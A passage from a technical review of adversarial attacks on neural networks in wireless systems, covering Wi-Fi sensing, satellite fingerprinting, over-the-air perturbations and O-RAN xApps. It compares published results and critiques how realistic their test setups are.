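| White-box | Activity | CSI-Bench | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| White-box | Identity | NTU-Fi | 8.2% | 7.0% |
| White-box | Identity | CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% |
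| Transferred from another model | Activity | NTU-Fi | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Transferred from another model | Activity | CSI-Bench | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| Universal | Activity | NTU-Fi | 59.1% | 30.3% |
| Universal | Activity | CSI-Bench | 72.3% | 20.5% |

For activity recognition, the limit cut success by about half or more in every case. These figures are averages, and success varied widely between models. On the NTU-Fi activity data, white-box attacks succeeded 4% of the time against the simplest network and 61% against the transformer.

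Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is inherently more resistant to attack than activity recognition, but they gave the attacker a harder goal for identification. Attacks on identification had to produce a particular person's label, while attacks on activity recognition could aim for any wrong label. Running both kinds of attack on both tasks would show whether the difference in resistance comes from the task or from the attacker's goal.

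They also describe their results as an upper bound on what an attacker could do, but the CSI-Bench identity result contradicts this. The attack's success rate was 5.4% with the limit on perturbations and 2.2% without it. Every perturbation within the limit was also available to the unlimited attack, so a perfect search would have done at least as well without the limit. The unlimited search therefore missed perturbations that would have worked.

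It is uncertain whether the limit describes real attackers. An attacker with a programmable radio can choose a separate value for every subcarrier, so the error in the receiver's channel estimate doesn't have to be smooth. The limit excludes uneven errors partly because a defender could notice them, so it reflects the attacker's need to avoid detection as much as physical constraints. The attack algorithm also reapplies the smoothing after each of its 100 steps, so the final perturbation may be smoother than a channel requires.

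However, this attacker knows the current CSI and delivers the perturbation exactly. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes acknowledge that they apply their attacks after preprocessing and have not checked the limit against real radio attacks. Their threat model includes malware on the device that processes the CSI, which could realistically have such direct access. The drop from 75% to 19% is good evidence that unrestricted attacks on recorded CSI overstate the danger from an attacker with a radio, but 19% is not an estimate of that attacker's success over the air.

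### Through a cable and through an emulator

An emulator supplies the attacker's transmitter and a controlled version of the attacker's signal path. *SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) used one to attack SatIQ, which authenticates messages from Iridium communication satellites. SatIQ compares the fingerprint of each message's opening section with a stored example from the same transmitter, and rejects the message if the two differ too much. The dataset contained 1.7 million messages, recorded over 40 days from 66 satellites.

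They connected two software-defined radios, one to transmit and one to receive, in three ways:

- **Cable.** The radios were joined directly, with an attenuator to protect the receiver.
- **Favourable channel.** The emulator reproduced a rural 3GPP channel with a direct path.
- **Difficult channel.** The emulator reproduced a dense urban 3GPP channel with many echoes and no direct path.

In the spoofing attack, the attacker replays a genuine opening section before a false message. The attacker's radio adds its own fingerprint, so Smailes and colleagues trained a neural network to alter the signal before transmission to cancel the effects of the radio and the channel. During training, they sent the network's output through the real radios and the emulator.

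The measure was SatIQ's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it accepts false messages as often as it rejects genuine ones. A higher rate is better for the attacker, because at 50% SatIQ does no better than chance.

| Connection | Plain replay | Replay with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Favourable channel | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Difficult channel | 26.4% | 26.5% |

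If they had tested only over the cable, the researchers would have concluded that plain replay works well and that the correction hardly helps. In the favourable channel, however, plain replay was much less effective, and the correction slightly more than made up for the loss. In the difficult channel, the correction achieved practically nothing.

The comparison isolates the channel because the radios, messages and clock stayed the same. In an outdoor test, weather, interference and antenna position could all change between runs, so a researcher could not tell which had made the correction fail. An emulator can also replay the same channel after the researcher swaps a radio. When Smailes and colleagues did this with new radios of the same type, the attack worked almost as well, so it did not depend on the flaws of one transmitter.

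For jamming, the connection made no significant difference. The researchers computed a signal that pushes a message's fingerprint away from the stored example. At about 30 to 40 dB below the victim's signal, it made SatIQ reject half of the genuine messages. Gaussian noise in earlier work had to be much stronger, at 2.7 dB below the victim's signal, so the computed signal used roughly 500 to 5,000 times less power.

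The jamming signal was probably insensitive to the channel because the researchers filtered it to a narrow band, where slightly delayed echoes hardly change a signal's shape. They also designed it to work at any phase. A spoofed fingerprint has to reproduce much finer details, which echoes easily blur.

Both radios in the emulator setup shared a clock, which made the attack easier by removing the frequency offset that can itself give a transmitter away. The channel models are also questionable, because they describe links from satellites to the ground, while the attacker in this study transmits from the ground near the receiving station. The results show how the attack depends on echoes, but not which of the two emulated channels an actual attacker would face.

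Parts of the study are still trace-driven. In the jamming test, the researchers added the attacker's signal to recorded satellite messages in software, so no receiver received both at once. They also simulated a poisoning attack, in which a series of messages gradually shifts SatIQ's stored example towards the attacker's fingerprint. They did not establish whether ordinary software-defined radios could transmit those messages accurately enough.

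### How the training data changes the victim

The outcome of an attack also depends on the victim's training data. Clark, Hauser and colleagues (2020), in *Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning Radio Frequency Systems*, trained the same modulation classifier on recorded, augmented and synthetic signals. They made the recordings over four months with two radios at a farm in Virginia, and augmented them by varying the noise, frequency offset and sample rate.

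The table shows accuracy on recorded test signals, estimated from the fitted trends for one million training examples per class. There were ten classes (nine modulations and pure noise), so guessing would give 10%.

| Training data | Accuracy on recorded signals |
|---|---|
| Recorded | 86% |
| Augmented, with distortions matched to the recordings | 79% |
| Augmented, with assumed distortions | 75% |
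| Synthetic, with assumed distortions | 22% |
| Synthetic, with distortions matched to the recordings | 20% |

The classifiers trained on synthetic signals did well on synthetic test signals, but their accuracy on recorded ones was generally no more than twice that of guessing. Adding more synthetic examples made little difference. The simulation left out everything that happens between the transmitter's and receiver's converters, such as echoes and amplifier distortion, so training on a more complete simulation might give much better results.

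A researcher who attacked one of these synthetic-trained classifiers in simulation could report a large drop in accuracy. On real signals, the same classifier would already be wrong about four times in five, leaving little accuracy for an attack to reduce. A classifier trained on recorded data is a more meaningful target, but the data takes a long time to collect. Clark and colleagues extrapolate that reaching 95% accuracy on the ten classes would take about three years of continuous recording.

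### Splitting recordings by day, place and device

Even the 86% is probably too high for a new site. Clark and colleagues cut their recordings into examples of 1,024 samples, separated by gaps at least as long, and kept 10% of the examples for testing. At the 40 kHz sample rate they use to estimate recording times, a 1,024-sample gap lasts about 26 milliseconds. A test example can therefore come from the same transmission as a training example, with nearly the same echoes, temperature and interference.

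This kind of split is especially misleading for fingerprinting. Suppose a researcher records ten sensors on one afternoon, each on a different desk. A model could tell them apart by the echoes around each desk without learning their hardware flaws. If the researcher shuffles all the examples before splitting them into training and test sets, the model could score close to 100%. If the sensors swap desks the next day, it could do worse than guessing. Clark and colleagues cite work by Sankhe and colleagues in which fingerprinting accuracy fell rapidly when the channel was not in the training data.

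To avoid the problem, a researcher has to keep whole groups of recordings out of training:

- **By day**, to test whether the model depends on the temperature, interference or furniture of one session.
- **By place**, to test whether it has learned the echoes of particular rooms.
- **By device**, to test whether it works with new hardware. A fingerprinting model has to see the transmitters it will identify, so here the researcher can hold out the receiver instead.

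A shuffled split can inflate the accuracy before the attack, so the fall looks larger than it would on data from another day. It can also make the model look harder to fool, because a strong cue such as the room gives it a large margin. This might explain some of the resistance that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found in identification. They divided each dataset 7:2:1 into training, validation and test data, and four of their five models identified the five people in CSI-Bench perfectly. If each person appeared mostly in one building, the models could have recognised the building. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes note that models trained on raw CSI do substantially worse with new devices, users and environments.

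The data used to compute an attack and the data used to test it should also come from different days. A universal perturbation computed on one day's recordings and tested on other recordings from the same day may exploit that day's channel. Restuccia and colleagues used separate sets to compute and test their perturbations but do not say whether the sets came from different days.

The choice of held-out device made a large difference in Smailes and colleagues' tests. Training their spoofing network also produced a detector for replayed messages. In the difficult channel, the detector had an equal error rate of 0.4%, compared with 26.4% for SatIQ, and the rate stayed at 0.4% with new radios of the same type. On an older set of replays made with a different type of radio, its error rate rose to 19.4%, slightly worse than SatIQ's 18.8%. Comparing each message with 16 stored examples instead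 of one lowered both error rates but widened the gap, to 15.9% for the detector and 7.7% for SatIQ.

The new radios of the same type had been too similar to the old ones to reveal this weakness. The detector may also have learned to recognise the test equipment, since only the replayed messages had passed through the laboratory's receiver.

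## Attacks transmitted over the air

An over-the-air test uses real radios and a real channel between the attacker and the model, but it can still be easier for the attacker than a real attack. For example, the two radios may share a clock, or the signal and the perturbation may come from the same antenna. These design choices explain much of the disagreement between published results.

### From simulation to a four-foot link

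*Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a transmitter can hide its modulation from an eavesdropper's classifier, which is the self-protect case. The researchers trained one classifier on RadioML 2018.01a and another on digital signals they generated themselves so that they would know the transmitted bits. One radio then sent signals with and without perturbations to a second radio 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) away.

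The conditions were favourable. A cable synchronised the radios' clocks, which removed the frequency offset between them. The researchers limited the RadioML signals they transmitted to those with an SNR above 25 dB. The perturbation also stayed aligned with the signal, as it does in any self-protect attack.

Accuracy was lower over the 4-foot link than in simulation, by 5.4% on clean signals and 3.7% on attacked ones. The gap in accuracy between clean and attacked signals, which measures the damage from the perturbation, was therefore slightly narrower over the link, so the 3.7% drop does not show that the attack worked better by radio. Sandler and colleagues attribute both losses to the classifier, which had seen only simulated signals in training.

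Increasing the distance from 4 to 16 feet weakened the received signal by 11.8 dB but reduced accuracy by less than 1%, with or without the attack. This is expected for a self-protect attack, because distance weakens the signal and the perturbation equally, leaving the PSR unchanged. The result does not show how far away a separate attacker could be and still succeed.

The researchers transmitted two good controls: Gaussian noise as strong as the perturbation, and the perturbation's own values in shuffled order. Shuffling keeps the power and the range of amplitudes but destroys the pattern. Neither control reduced accuracy substantially on the generated signals, so the loss of accuracy under attack came from the pattern.

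The choice of strong signals probably mattered. In a separate simulation, Sandler and colleagues added noise after the perturbation. Universal perturbations lost all their effect as this noise increased, while perturbations computed for each signal still worked when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. A perturbation 14 dB below the signal is 11 dB above the noise at an SNR of 25 dB, but would be 4 dB below the noise at an SNR of 10 dB.

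The decoding test used a perturbation 14 dB below the signal, and the bit error rate rose by less than 1% compared with equally strong noise. However, the researchers recovered the signal's timing and phase by comparing it with a copy of what they had sent. A real receiver knows only parts of the signal in advance, such as the preamble, so it might make more errors.

### Moving the perturbation to a second radio

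Sandler and colleagues also sent universal perturbations from a separate radio with random delays. This is the cover attack that Flowers and colleagues had left to future work, although Sandler and colleagues meant it to protect friendly transmitters. They imagine one drone in a swarm transmitting perturbations for the others, whose radios cannot alter their own waveforms.

The separate transmitter was moderately less effective than one that perturbed its own signal. The researchers had only two radios, so one of them both transmitted and received the victim's signal. They randomised the timing of the perturbation but do not report disconnecting the clock cable, so there was probably still no frequency offset.

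Independent clocks could have made this attack much weaker. At the study's 5 GHz carrier frequency, a realistic clock mismatch of two parts per million produces a frequency offset of 10 kHz, which is 0.1% of the sample rate for a radio that takes 10 million samples a second. Over the 1,024 samples of a RadioML 2018.01a example, this offset rotates the perturbation's phase by slightly more than a full circle. Only about 2% of the useful component would remain in the first-order formula for the change in loss.

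A constant phase error is easier to handle than one that changes while the classifier records its input. Sandler and colleagues rotated their training signals by random phases when they designed the universal perturbations, and they found this crucial for making the attack work over the air. Random rotation prepares a perturbation for an unknown phase, but not for a changing one.

### An attacker with its own clock

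Liu and colleagues tested an attacker with an independent clock and no information about when the victim would transmit. Their attack, RAFA, targets a neural network called FIRE. In many mobile networks, phones transmit on one frequency and receive on another. The base station can measure the channel on the frequency the phone transmits on, but to aim its own signal it needs the channel on the frequency the phone receives on. FIRE predicts that channel from the measured one.

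The researchers rebuilt FIRE and trained it on measurements from a 10-by-7-metre laboratory. A Wi-Fi router with four antennas acted as the base station, and a radio acted as the phone, transmitting from 16 positions in the room. The attacker had one antenna at a fixed position and estimated its channel to the base station by listening to the base station's transmissions. It then computed a universal perturbation for this channel that was meant to tolerate timing and phase errors.

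Liu and colleagues measured the SNR of FIRE's prediction, the ratio of the true channel's power to the prediction error's power. Without an attack, the SNR was 17.8 dB, so the error had about 1.7% of the channel's power. RAFA reduced the SNR by 4.06 dB on average, which makes the error's power about two and a half times as large. In a tenth of cases, the SNR fell by more than 7.15 dB.

They capped each value of the perturbation at 20% of the average amplitude of the phone's channel estimates. This limit kept the perturbation's average power at the base station below 5% of the phone's, a PSR below −13 dB. They calculated that the less accurate prediction would reduce a user's data rate by 27%, but did not measure the data rate on a working link.

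The paper's figures for its two baselines are inconsistent. In the results section, RAFA's effect was 2.21 times that of an ordinary universal perturbation and 2.14 times that of Gaussian noise, which implies that the baselines caused drops of about 1.8 and 1.9 dB. The introduction gives the drop from noise as 2.1 dB, perhaps because someone mistook the ratio for a value in decibels. By either figure, the ordinary universal perturbation did no better than noise.

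Liu and colleagues also weakened the noise control by giving every method the same limit on peak value, not the same average power. Gaussian noise rarely reaches its peak, so it may have had much less power than RAFA's perturbation, which could explain some of RAFA's advantage over noise. The ordinary universal perturbation is a better comparison because a similar algorithm produced it under the same limit.

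### What the attacker needs to know

Liu and colleagues removed parts of RAFA one at a time to see which mattered, using the data from the radio experiment. When the attack had no knowledge of the attacker's channel, its effect on FIRE shrank by 59.5%. The same reduction would cut the 4.06 dB measured by radio to about 1.6 dB, less than the drop caused by noise. This result agrees with the simulations by Kim and colleagues, in which an attacker who ignored the channel achieved little.

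Removing the attack's protection against timing and phase errors reduced its effect by only 7.5%. FIRE, the victim, corrects frequency offsets and differences in packet-detection time before it makes a prediction, which probably removes some of these errors. Synchronisation may therefore matter more in attacks on systems without these corrections.

The result was quite different for DLoc, a model that locates a phone from its channels to four routers with 16 antennas in total. DLoc's developers had used a robot to record true positions. Liu and colleagues did not have the robot, so they tested the attack on the developers' recordings. The attacker still had one antenna, but the budget rose to 50%.

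| Attack on DLoc | Increase in median error |
|---|---|
| RAFA | 0.71 m |
| RAFA without protection against timing and phase errors | About 0.19 m |
| Ordinary universal perturbation | 0.02 m |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 m |

DLoc's median error was 1.04 metres before the attack. The second row is calculated from the reported 73.4% loss of effect. The two baselines come from the results section, but the introduction gives 2 centimetres for noise, so they may be swapped in one of the two sections. Both values are small compared with RAFA's.

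Liu and colleagues explain that misalignment matters more for DLoc because the perturbation has to reach four routers rather than one. However, they drew the attacker's channels in this test at random from those in the dataset, rather than placing an attacker at a position in the building. If they drew a channel for each router separately, the four together might not match any single position.

In a simulation against FIRE with a budget of 30%, an attacker who knew the current input reduced the SNR by 10.97 dB, compared with 7.77 dB for RAFA, which lacks that knowledge. Simulations that assume this knowledge therefore overstate the threat. The 7.77 dB is not directly comparable with the 4.06 dB measured by radio, because the radio test used a budget of 20%. If the added error is proportional to the perturbation's power, 7.77 dB at 30% corresponds to about 5 dB at 20%.

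Knowledge of the model mattered less. Liu and colleagues computed the perturbation on a substitute network with a different architecture, and it still reduced FIRE's SNR by 5.7 dB at a budget of 25%, only 0.5 dB less than the white-box attack. This test was also trace-driven, and the substitute's training data came from the same laboratory as FIRE's. An attacker who could collect data only in another building might be less effective.

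### A router that perturbs its own signal

*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, 2026), the newest radio test, uses an attack defensively, to stop a device from using CSI to recognise what people in a room are doing. Its system, GRAW, runs on the Wi-Fi router and perturbs the preamble that the device uses to estimate the channel.

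This arrangement removes the attacker's channel from the problem. The device divides the preamble it receives by the preamble x it expects. If the router adds b to x, the estimate (leaving out noise) is

ĥ = h(x + b)/x = h(1 + b/x).

The preamble x and the perturbation b pass through the same channel h, so the relative error b/x does not depend on where the device is. The perturbation also comes from the same oscillator as the rest of the signal, so the device's frequency correction works for both. In RAFA, the attacker's perturbation shared neither the channel nor the oscillator of the signal it attacked.

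The router still has to act before an activity ends, without knowing which part the device will analyse. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues first used a substitute model to compute perturbations for complete recorded activities. They then trained a generator to imitate these perturbations from only the five most recent channel estimates. They call this "zero-knowledge" because the router needs no information about the target model, but it does need labelled recordings of the activities it is meant to hide.

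In the live test, two software-defined radios, each with two antennas, acted as the router and the device. Attack success is the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes, so 50% means that accuracy halved. At a PSR of −4 dB, attack success was over 50% and 99.7% of packets arrived correctly. At −3 dB, 96.3% of packets arrived correctly. At −2 dB, the activity classifier did no better than guessing.

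A fingerprinting or modulation attack would probably disrupt communication at such a high PSR, but GRAW leaves the data part of each packet untouched. The errors it does cause are concentrated in a few packets whose channel estimates are badly wrong. At −4 dB, the bit error rate was 0.03%. If these errors were spread evenly over packets of 8,000 bits, only about 9% of packets would arrive intact. Bit error rate alone would therefore make the link seem much worse than it is for users.

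The study compares GRAW only with other designed attacks, not with random noise of equal power. It therefore shows that GRAW often needs less power than its competitors, but not how much of the damage at −4 dB comes from its design. Ordinary routers do not let their owners alter the preamble, so the researchers expect that manufacturers would have to build in this feature.

### An attack on images sent by radio

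In *Magmaw*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Chang, Sun and colleagues attack radio links in which neural networks replace the usual separate stages. One network can turn an image directly into a radio signal, and another can recover the image. The attack is meant to work across several types of data, not only images.

Sample results posted with the code use PSNR and MS-SSIM to show how much a black-box attack degraded images received by radio. PSNR is higher when an image matches the original more closely. MS-SSIM compares the structure of the two images and is 1 for a perfect match.

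| Image | PSNR | MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated output | 34.37 dB | 0.940 |
| Received by radio, no attack | 33.30 dB | 0.927 |
| Received by radio, black-box attack | 25.81 dB | 0.724 |

Chang and colleagues include a radio result without an attack, which separates the effect of the link from that of the attack. Moving to a real radio link raised the squared error by only about 1 dB, while the attack raised it by a further 7.5 dB, making it between five and six times as large. However, the sample output includes no noise control.

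### When real conditions helped the attacker

At low PSRs, GRAW's live attack succeeded more often than the same method in offline processing, although researchers usually expect a real radio link to weaken an attack. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues attribute the difference to distortions from radio hardware, such as converter nonlinearity and frequency offsets, which the offline calculation leaves out. These distortions may happen to push the classifier further towards a wrong answer.

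Another possibility is that the activity classifier was less reliable on live signals. The success measure divides by the accuracy without an attack, which corrects for extra mistakes on clean signals if the researchers measured that accuracy live. But a classifier can become less certain without making more mistakes, and a weak perturbation could then change its answer. Sending random noise of the same power in both settings would help show whether the classifier had become more sensitive to perturbations in general or only to GRAW.

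*An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) gives a clearer example of a victim becoming easier to fool. The study used six software-defined radios of the same model in a laboratory: four legitimate transmitters, an attacker and an access point that identified transmitters with a neural network. The attacker used no designed perturbations.

The network identified the transmitters with 99.95% accuracy in training. Two hours later, with the transmitters in other positions, it mistook device 4 for device 3 in 98.71% of cases. The channels at the two times were quite different, and the researchers conclude that the network had not learned to recognise the hardware independently of its surroundings.

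An attacker can exploit such consistent mistakes. In the replay test, the attacker recorded the transmitters from a position about 2 metres from the access point, and the researchers report that 95.96% of replays succeeded. It is unclear whether the attacker's radio transmitted these recordings or the researchers fed them directly to the network. Retransmission could have made the replays less convincing, as it did in Restuccia and colleagues' experiment with five radios.

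In a second test, the attacker simply transmitted its own signals. When these repeated the frame used in training, the network classified 98.06% of them as device 4. With random frames, the most common classification was device 3, at 48.03%. The network had apparently learned the frame's content and the access point's surroundings as well as the hardware flaws, and an attacker in the same room could reproduce the first two.

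The lower figure means that random frames made it harder to impersonate one particular device. They did not keep the attacker out, because the network could choose only among the four legitimate devices and so accepted every signal as coming from one of them. When the researchers let the network reject signals it classified with less than 95% confidence, it rejected 21.19% of one kind of frame and 5.13% of the other. The table and the text are inconsistent about which rate belongs to which kind, but most of the attacker's signals were accepted in both cases.

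These replay and impersonation results have no matching simulation, so they do not measure the gap between simulation and reality. They do show how a victim can look harder to fool when it is tested under the conditions it was trained in.

### A LoRa attack that stayed in software

Ma and colleagues report one of the highest success rates for an attacker with little information, but they added the perturbation at the model's input and did not transmit it over the air. They recorded signals from LoRa devices (LoRa is a long-range, low-power radio standard) in an office with a clear 2-metre path to the receiver.

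In the most demanding test, the victim model had to identify ten LoRa devices. The attacker knew neither these devices nor the model, and computed a universal perturbation using ten other devices and a different type of neural network. At a PSR of −18 dB, the perturbation caused the model to mislabel 81.7% of packets, while Gaussian noise of the same power caused almost no errors. The paper's conclusion gives 80.5% and does not explain the difference.

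The attacker had "almost no" prior knowledge only in a limited sense, because its setup resembled the victim's. Five of the attacker's devices were the same model as the victim's ten. Both sets of recordings appear to come from the same receiver, and the attacker prepared its signals in the same way as the victim. A different receiver or an unfamiliar preparation step could make the perturbation less effective.

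Ma and colleagues examined timing, which many software tests leave out. A LoRa packet starts with eight identical preamble symbols, each lasting about 1 millisecond at their settings. Their simulated attacker needs the first two symbols to detect the packet, and the perturbation begins up to a millisecond later. This leaves 63% to 75% of the preamble to attack. The delayed perturbation was less effective than one covering the whole preamble, but more effective than an unsynchronised one. Extra power made up for most of the loss.

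The perturbation also still worked on recordings made about four months after those used to design it. Against a convolutional network, its success rate stayed close to 84% on all the test days at a PSR of −16 dB. This is evidence that the attack does not depend on one day's interference or temperature, although the transmitter and receiver were in the same favourable arrangement throughout.

Turning the perturbation into a radio signal remains untested. The model's input is a spectrogram, which shows how a signal's power is spread across frequencies over time. Adding two radio waves does not add their spectrograms, because the waves can reinforce or cancel each other. There may be no radio signal that produces the computed change in every packet. The PSR of −18 dB applies to values in the spectrogram, so it cannot be converted directly into a transmitter's power.

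### Why the results disagree

The studies put the perturbation into the victim's input in quite different ways.

| Study | Source of the perturbation | Clocks | Place | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandler and colleagues, main test | Victim's own transmitter | Shared by cable | 4 to 16 feet | Modulation classifier |
| Liu and colleagues, radio test | Separate radio | Independent | One laboratory | Channel predictor |
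| Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, live test | The router itself | Signal and perturbation share the router's clock | One indoor setting | Activity classifier |
| Ma and colleagues | Software | Delay simulated | Recordings at 2 metres | Fingerprinting model |

Results differ most for universal perturbations sent from a separate radio. These worked in Sandler and colleagues' second test without knowledge of the attacker's channel, but in Liu and colleagues' test an ordinary universal perturbation did no better than noise.

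The number of unknown values in the channel probably explains much of this difference. Sandler and colleagues used a short, direct path, so the channel mostly applied one phase to the whole perturbation, which they had designed to work under random phases. Liu and colleagues attacked channel estimates across many Wi-Fi subcarriers in a room full of metal cupboards and other reflectors. The channel could change the perturbation by a different amount on each subcarrier, and designing for one unknown phase would not correct for that.

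An attacker's knowledge of the channel also goes out of date. RAFA took an average of 13 seconds to compute a perturbation, but Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues estimate that a 5 GHz Wi-Fi channel changes within about 20 milliseconds when a person moves at walking speed. RAFA could work in the laboratory because its attacker and base station stayed still. In a busy room, the attacker's channel could change hundreds of times before the perturbation was ready, although a strong direct path would change less than the reflections.

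The power a separate attacker needs also depends on its distance from the base station. RAFA's PSR of less than −13 dB applies at the base station, so the attacker may still need to transmit at high power. If the attacker's signal loses 20 dB more than the phone's on the way there, the attacker must transmit with 7 dB more power than the phone, or about five times as much, to reach a PSR of −13 dB.

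The choice of victim model can matter as much as the radio link, so two researchers using the same radios in the same room but attacking different models could disagree about whether an attack is practical. Ma and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on the same LoRa recordings, and all identified more than 92% of packets correctly without an attack. A universal perturbation fooled a recurrent network about 80% of the time at a PSR of −40 dB. A similar success rate against a convolutional network required a PSR of −16 dB, or about 250 times the power.

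Success rates are also difficult to compare because their definitions differ. If an attack reduces a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 45%, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues would report 50% success, while Ma and colleagues would report 55% because they include errors that occurred before the attack. The highest possible values differ as well. A strong universal perturbation often makes the classifier attribute every packet to the same device. If ten devices send equal numbers of packets, that label is still right for a tenth of them, so success cannot exceed 90%. RAFA's drop of 4.06 dB has no equivalent on either scale because FIRE predicts a channel, not a label.

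The tests would not be equivalent even if their PSRs were equal. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues calculate PSR from amplitudes in the transmitted preamble. If they use the usual conversion to decibels, −4 dB means the perturbation has about 40% of the preamble's power. RAFA's perturbation travelled over a separate channel from the phone's signal and had less than 5% of that signal's power at the base station.

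## Attacks tested in mobile-network testbeds

An attacker who transmits over the air has to get a perturbation through a channel and a receiver. In an Open RAN (O-RAN) mobile network, an attacker may be able to avoid both by changing the measurements that the network's control programs read. The realism of a test then depends less on the radio channel than on what the attacker can read and write, how quickly the attack has to work, and how the network reacts to a wrong decision.

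### Controllers and the measurements they read

O-RAN divides a base station into a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit. Two controllers supervise these units. The near-real-time controller runs xApps, which respond within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. It collects data from the base station and sends commands back over an interface called E2. The non-real-time controller runs rApps, which take longer than a second and often work over minutes or hours. It also sends policies to the near-real-time controller, such as how readily to move phones between cells.

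Most of these programs read key performance measurements (KPMs), such as throughput, block error rate, the modulation and coding scheme in use, and the share of a cell's radio resources that its users occupy. For example, the xApp in *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) reads the recent history of eight KPMs. Its decision affects the network and therefore the next measurements, so the xApp and the network form a closed loop.

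Some xApps read the radio signal as I/Q samples, which only certain base stations can supply. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) explain in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* that with the O-RAN Alliance's "split 7.2x", the radio unit does the lowest-level signal processing and the controller receives mainly KPMs. With "split 8", the distributed unit does this processing and can forward I/Q samples. An attack on an xApp that reads I/Q samples is therefore relevant to split 8 but not to split 7.2x.

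### What the attacker may read and write

xApps share a database, so a malicious xApp with permission to write to it can change what another xApp reads. Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, review the rules meant to prevent this. Each xApp needs a certificate signed by the operator, the controller checks the software for tampering, and access policies limit each xApp to the data it needs. Gajjar and colleagues argue that malicious code could stay dormant until after approval, or that an operator could grant write access by mistake.

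Their experiments start with an attacker who already has access, so they show what an intruder could do but don't test these rules or show how hard it is to gain access.

A testbed without an operator's protections may also run faster than a real network. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (2026) notes that encrypting E2 traffic with IPsec, a standard internet security protocol, adds 57 bytes and some delay to every packet.

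An attacker with write access also has less need for small perturbations. The attacker could replace a record of a jammed signal with an old record of a clean one, without knowing anything about the model. A designed perturbation is useful mainly if it is harder to notice than this replacement, so a test should compare the two.

Some attackers need no access to the database. According to *C-RE-ACT* (2026), the O-RAN Alliance's threat assessment lists 56 risks, 34 of which involve degraded performance or denial of service. The attacker in that study can drop 10% of the messages on an interface or delay them by 10 milliseconds, hoping the operator will mistake the attack for an ordinary fault.

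### Simulators, emulators and laboratory networks

ns-3 is a simulator that follows individual packets through a network. *ns-O-RAN* (2023) describes an extension that connects it to a real near-real-time controller, so that an xApp can control simulated phones. Researchers have used it to test handovers, in which a phone moves from one cell to another, in large 5G networks.

*Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks* (2022) warns that the simulation in this arrangement can fall out of step with the controller, which is designed to handle events in real time. If the simulation ran at half speed, an attacker would have twice as long to compute each perturbation.

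Colosseum, at Northeastern University in the US, uses real radios and a channel emulator. The emulator has 128 software-defined radios and 64 programmable chips (*Driving Innovation in 6G Wireless Technologies*, 2024). Researchers can run real network software on Colosseum and reproduce the radio conditions of an actual site (*Colosseum*, 2024).

Laboratory networks run similar software, such as the open-source srsRAN, but their radios usually transmit over the air. Most of these networks are small, often with one base station and one phone.

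| Testbed | Scheduling and retransmission | Mobility | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| ns-3 with ns-O-RAN | Simulated protocols, with a formula for the chance that a data block fails | Simulated movement and handovers | Many simulated users and cells |
| Colosseum | Real network software reacting to real reception errors | Programmed changes in the emulated channel | Generated traffic, limited by the number of radios |
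| Small laboratory network | Real network software reacting to real reception errors | Usually none | Generated traffic from one or a few devices |

The four attack studies below used small laboratory networks (two studies) or simpler simulators (two studies) rather than ns-3 or Colosseum.

### Attacks on an interference detector

In *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023) attacked an xApp that identifies the type of interference at a base station. The base station switches to a simpler modulation if the xApp reports a chirp (a tone that sweeps across frequencies) and changes frequency if it reports a constant tone. A malicious xApp with full knowledge of the model altered images of the received signal before the classifier read them.

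The base station and its users were simulated in MATLAB, although the title includes the word "Experimental." A small web server stood in for the controller's shared database.

The researchers trained one classifier on a public dataset of signals from radio hardware, and it reached 98.5% accuracy. The dataset does not give the strength of the interference in each example, so they could not use it to calculate the effect on a network. For that, they trained a second classifier on 12,000 synthetic signals. It reached 99.9% accuracy, but projected gradient descent reduced this to zero with a perturbation size of 0.04, which the researchers describe as a 4% change to each pixel.

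In the simulated network, the attack reduced average capacity and increased the number of lost bits, although the researchers show these effects only in plots. The hardware-signal and network results come from different models and different data. An evaluator who read only that the xApp ran in a laboratory O-RAN system could easily miss this difference.

Sapavath and colleagues attribute the lost bits to the switch to a simpler modulation when the xApp mistakes other signals for a chirp. But a simpler modulation normally reduces errors. The bits were more likely lost because the base station stayed on a jammed frequency when it should have moved to another.

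Chiejina and colleagues replaced the simulated network with a real one. They ran the base station and the phone with srsRAN on software-defined radios and used another radio as a jammer. They also trained their models on 10,000 spectrograms and 25,286 sets of KPMs from this testbed.

Their xApp detects only whether a jammer is present. If it finds one, the base station adapts its modulation to the conditions; otherwise, the base station uses the fastest modulation available. The attack again assumes full knowledge of the model, and uses a malicious xApp to make a jammed signal look clean. This xApp edits the stored spectrogram, which avoids the problem in Ma and colleagues' LoRa attack that no radio signal may be able to produce the computed change.

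| Data read by the xApp | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Time for one control loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrograms | 98% | 0% | 545.7 ms |
| KPMs | 97.9% | 3.7% | 55.8 ms |

In the network test, the phone sent data for 90 seconds without jamming and 90 seconds with it. The attacks clearly reduced throughput and increased the block error rate. The jammer was deliberately strong, so these results don't show how much effect a weaker one would have.

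The service loss also depends on a control that Chiejina and colleagues added to srsRAN, which lets the xApp switch off adaptive modulation. Ordinary 4G and 5G base stations adapt their modulation automatically, within milliseconds. In a network where xApps cannot switch this off, the same wrong output would do much less harm.

### How much time the attacker has

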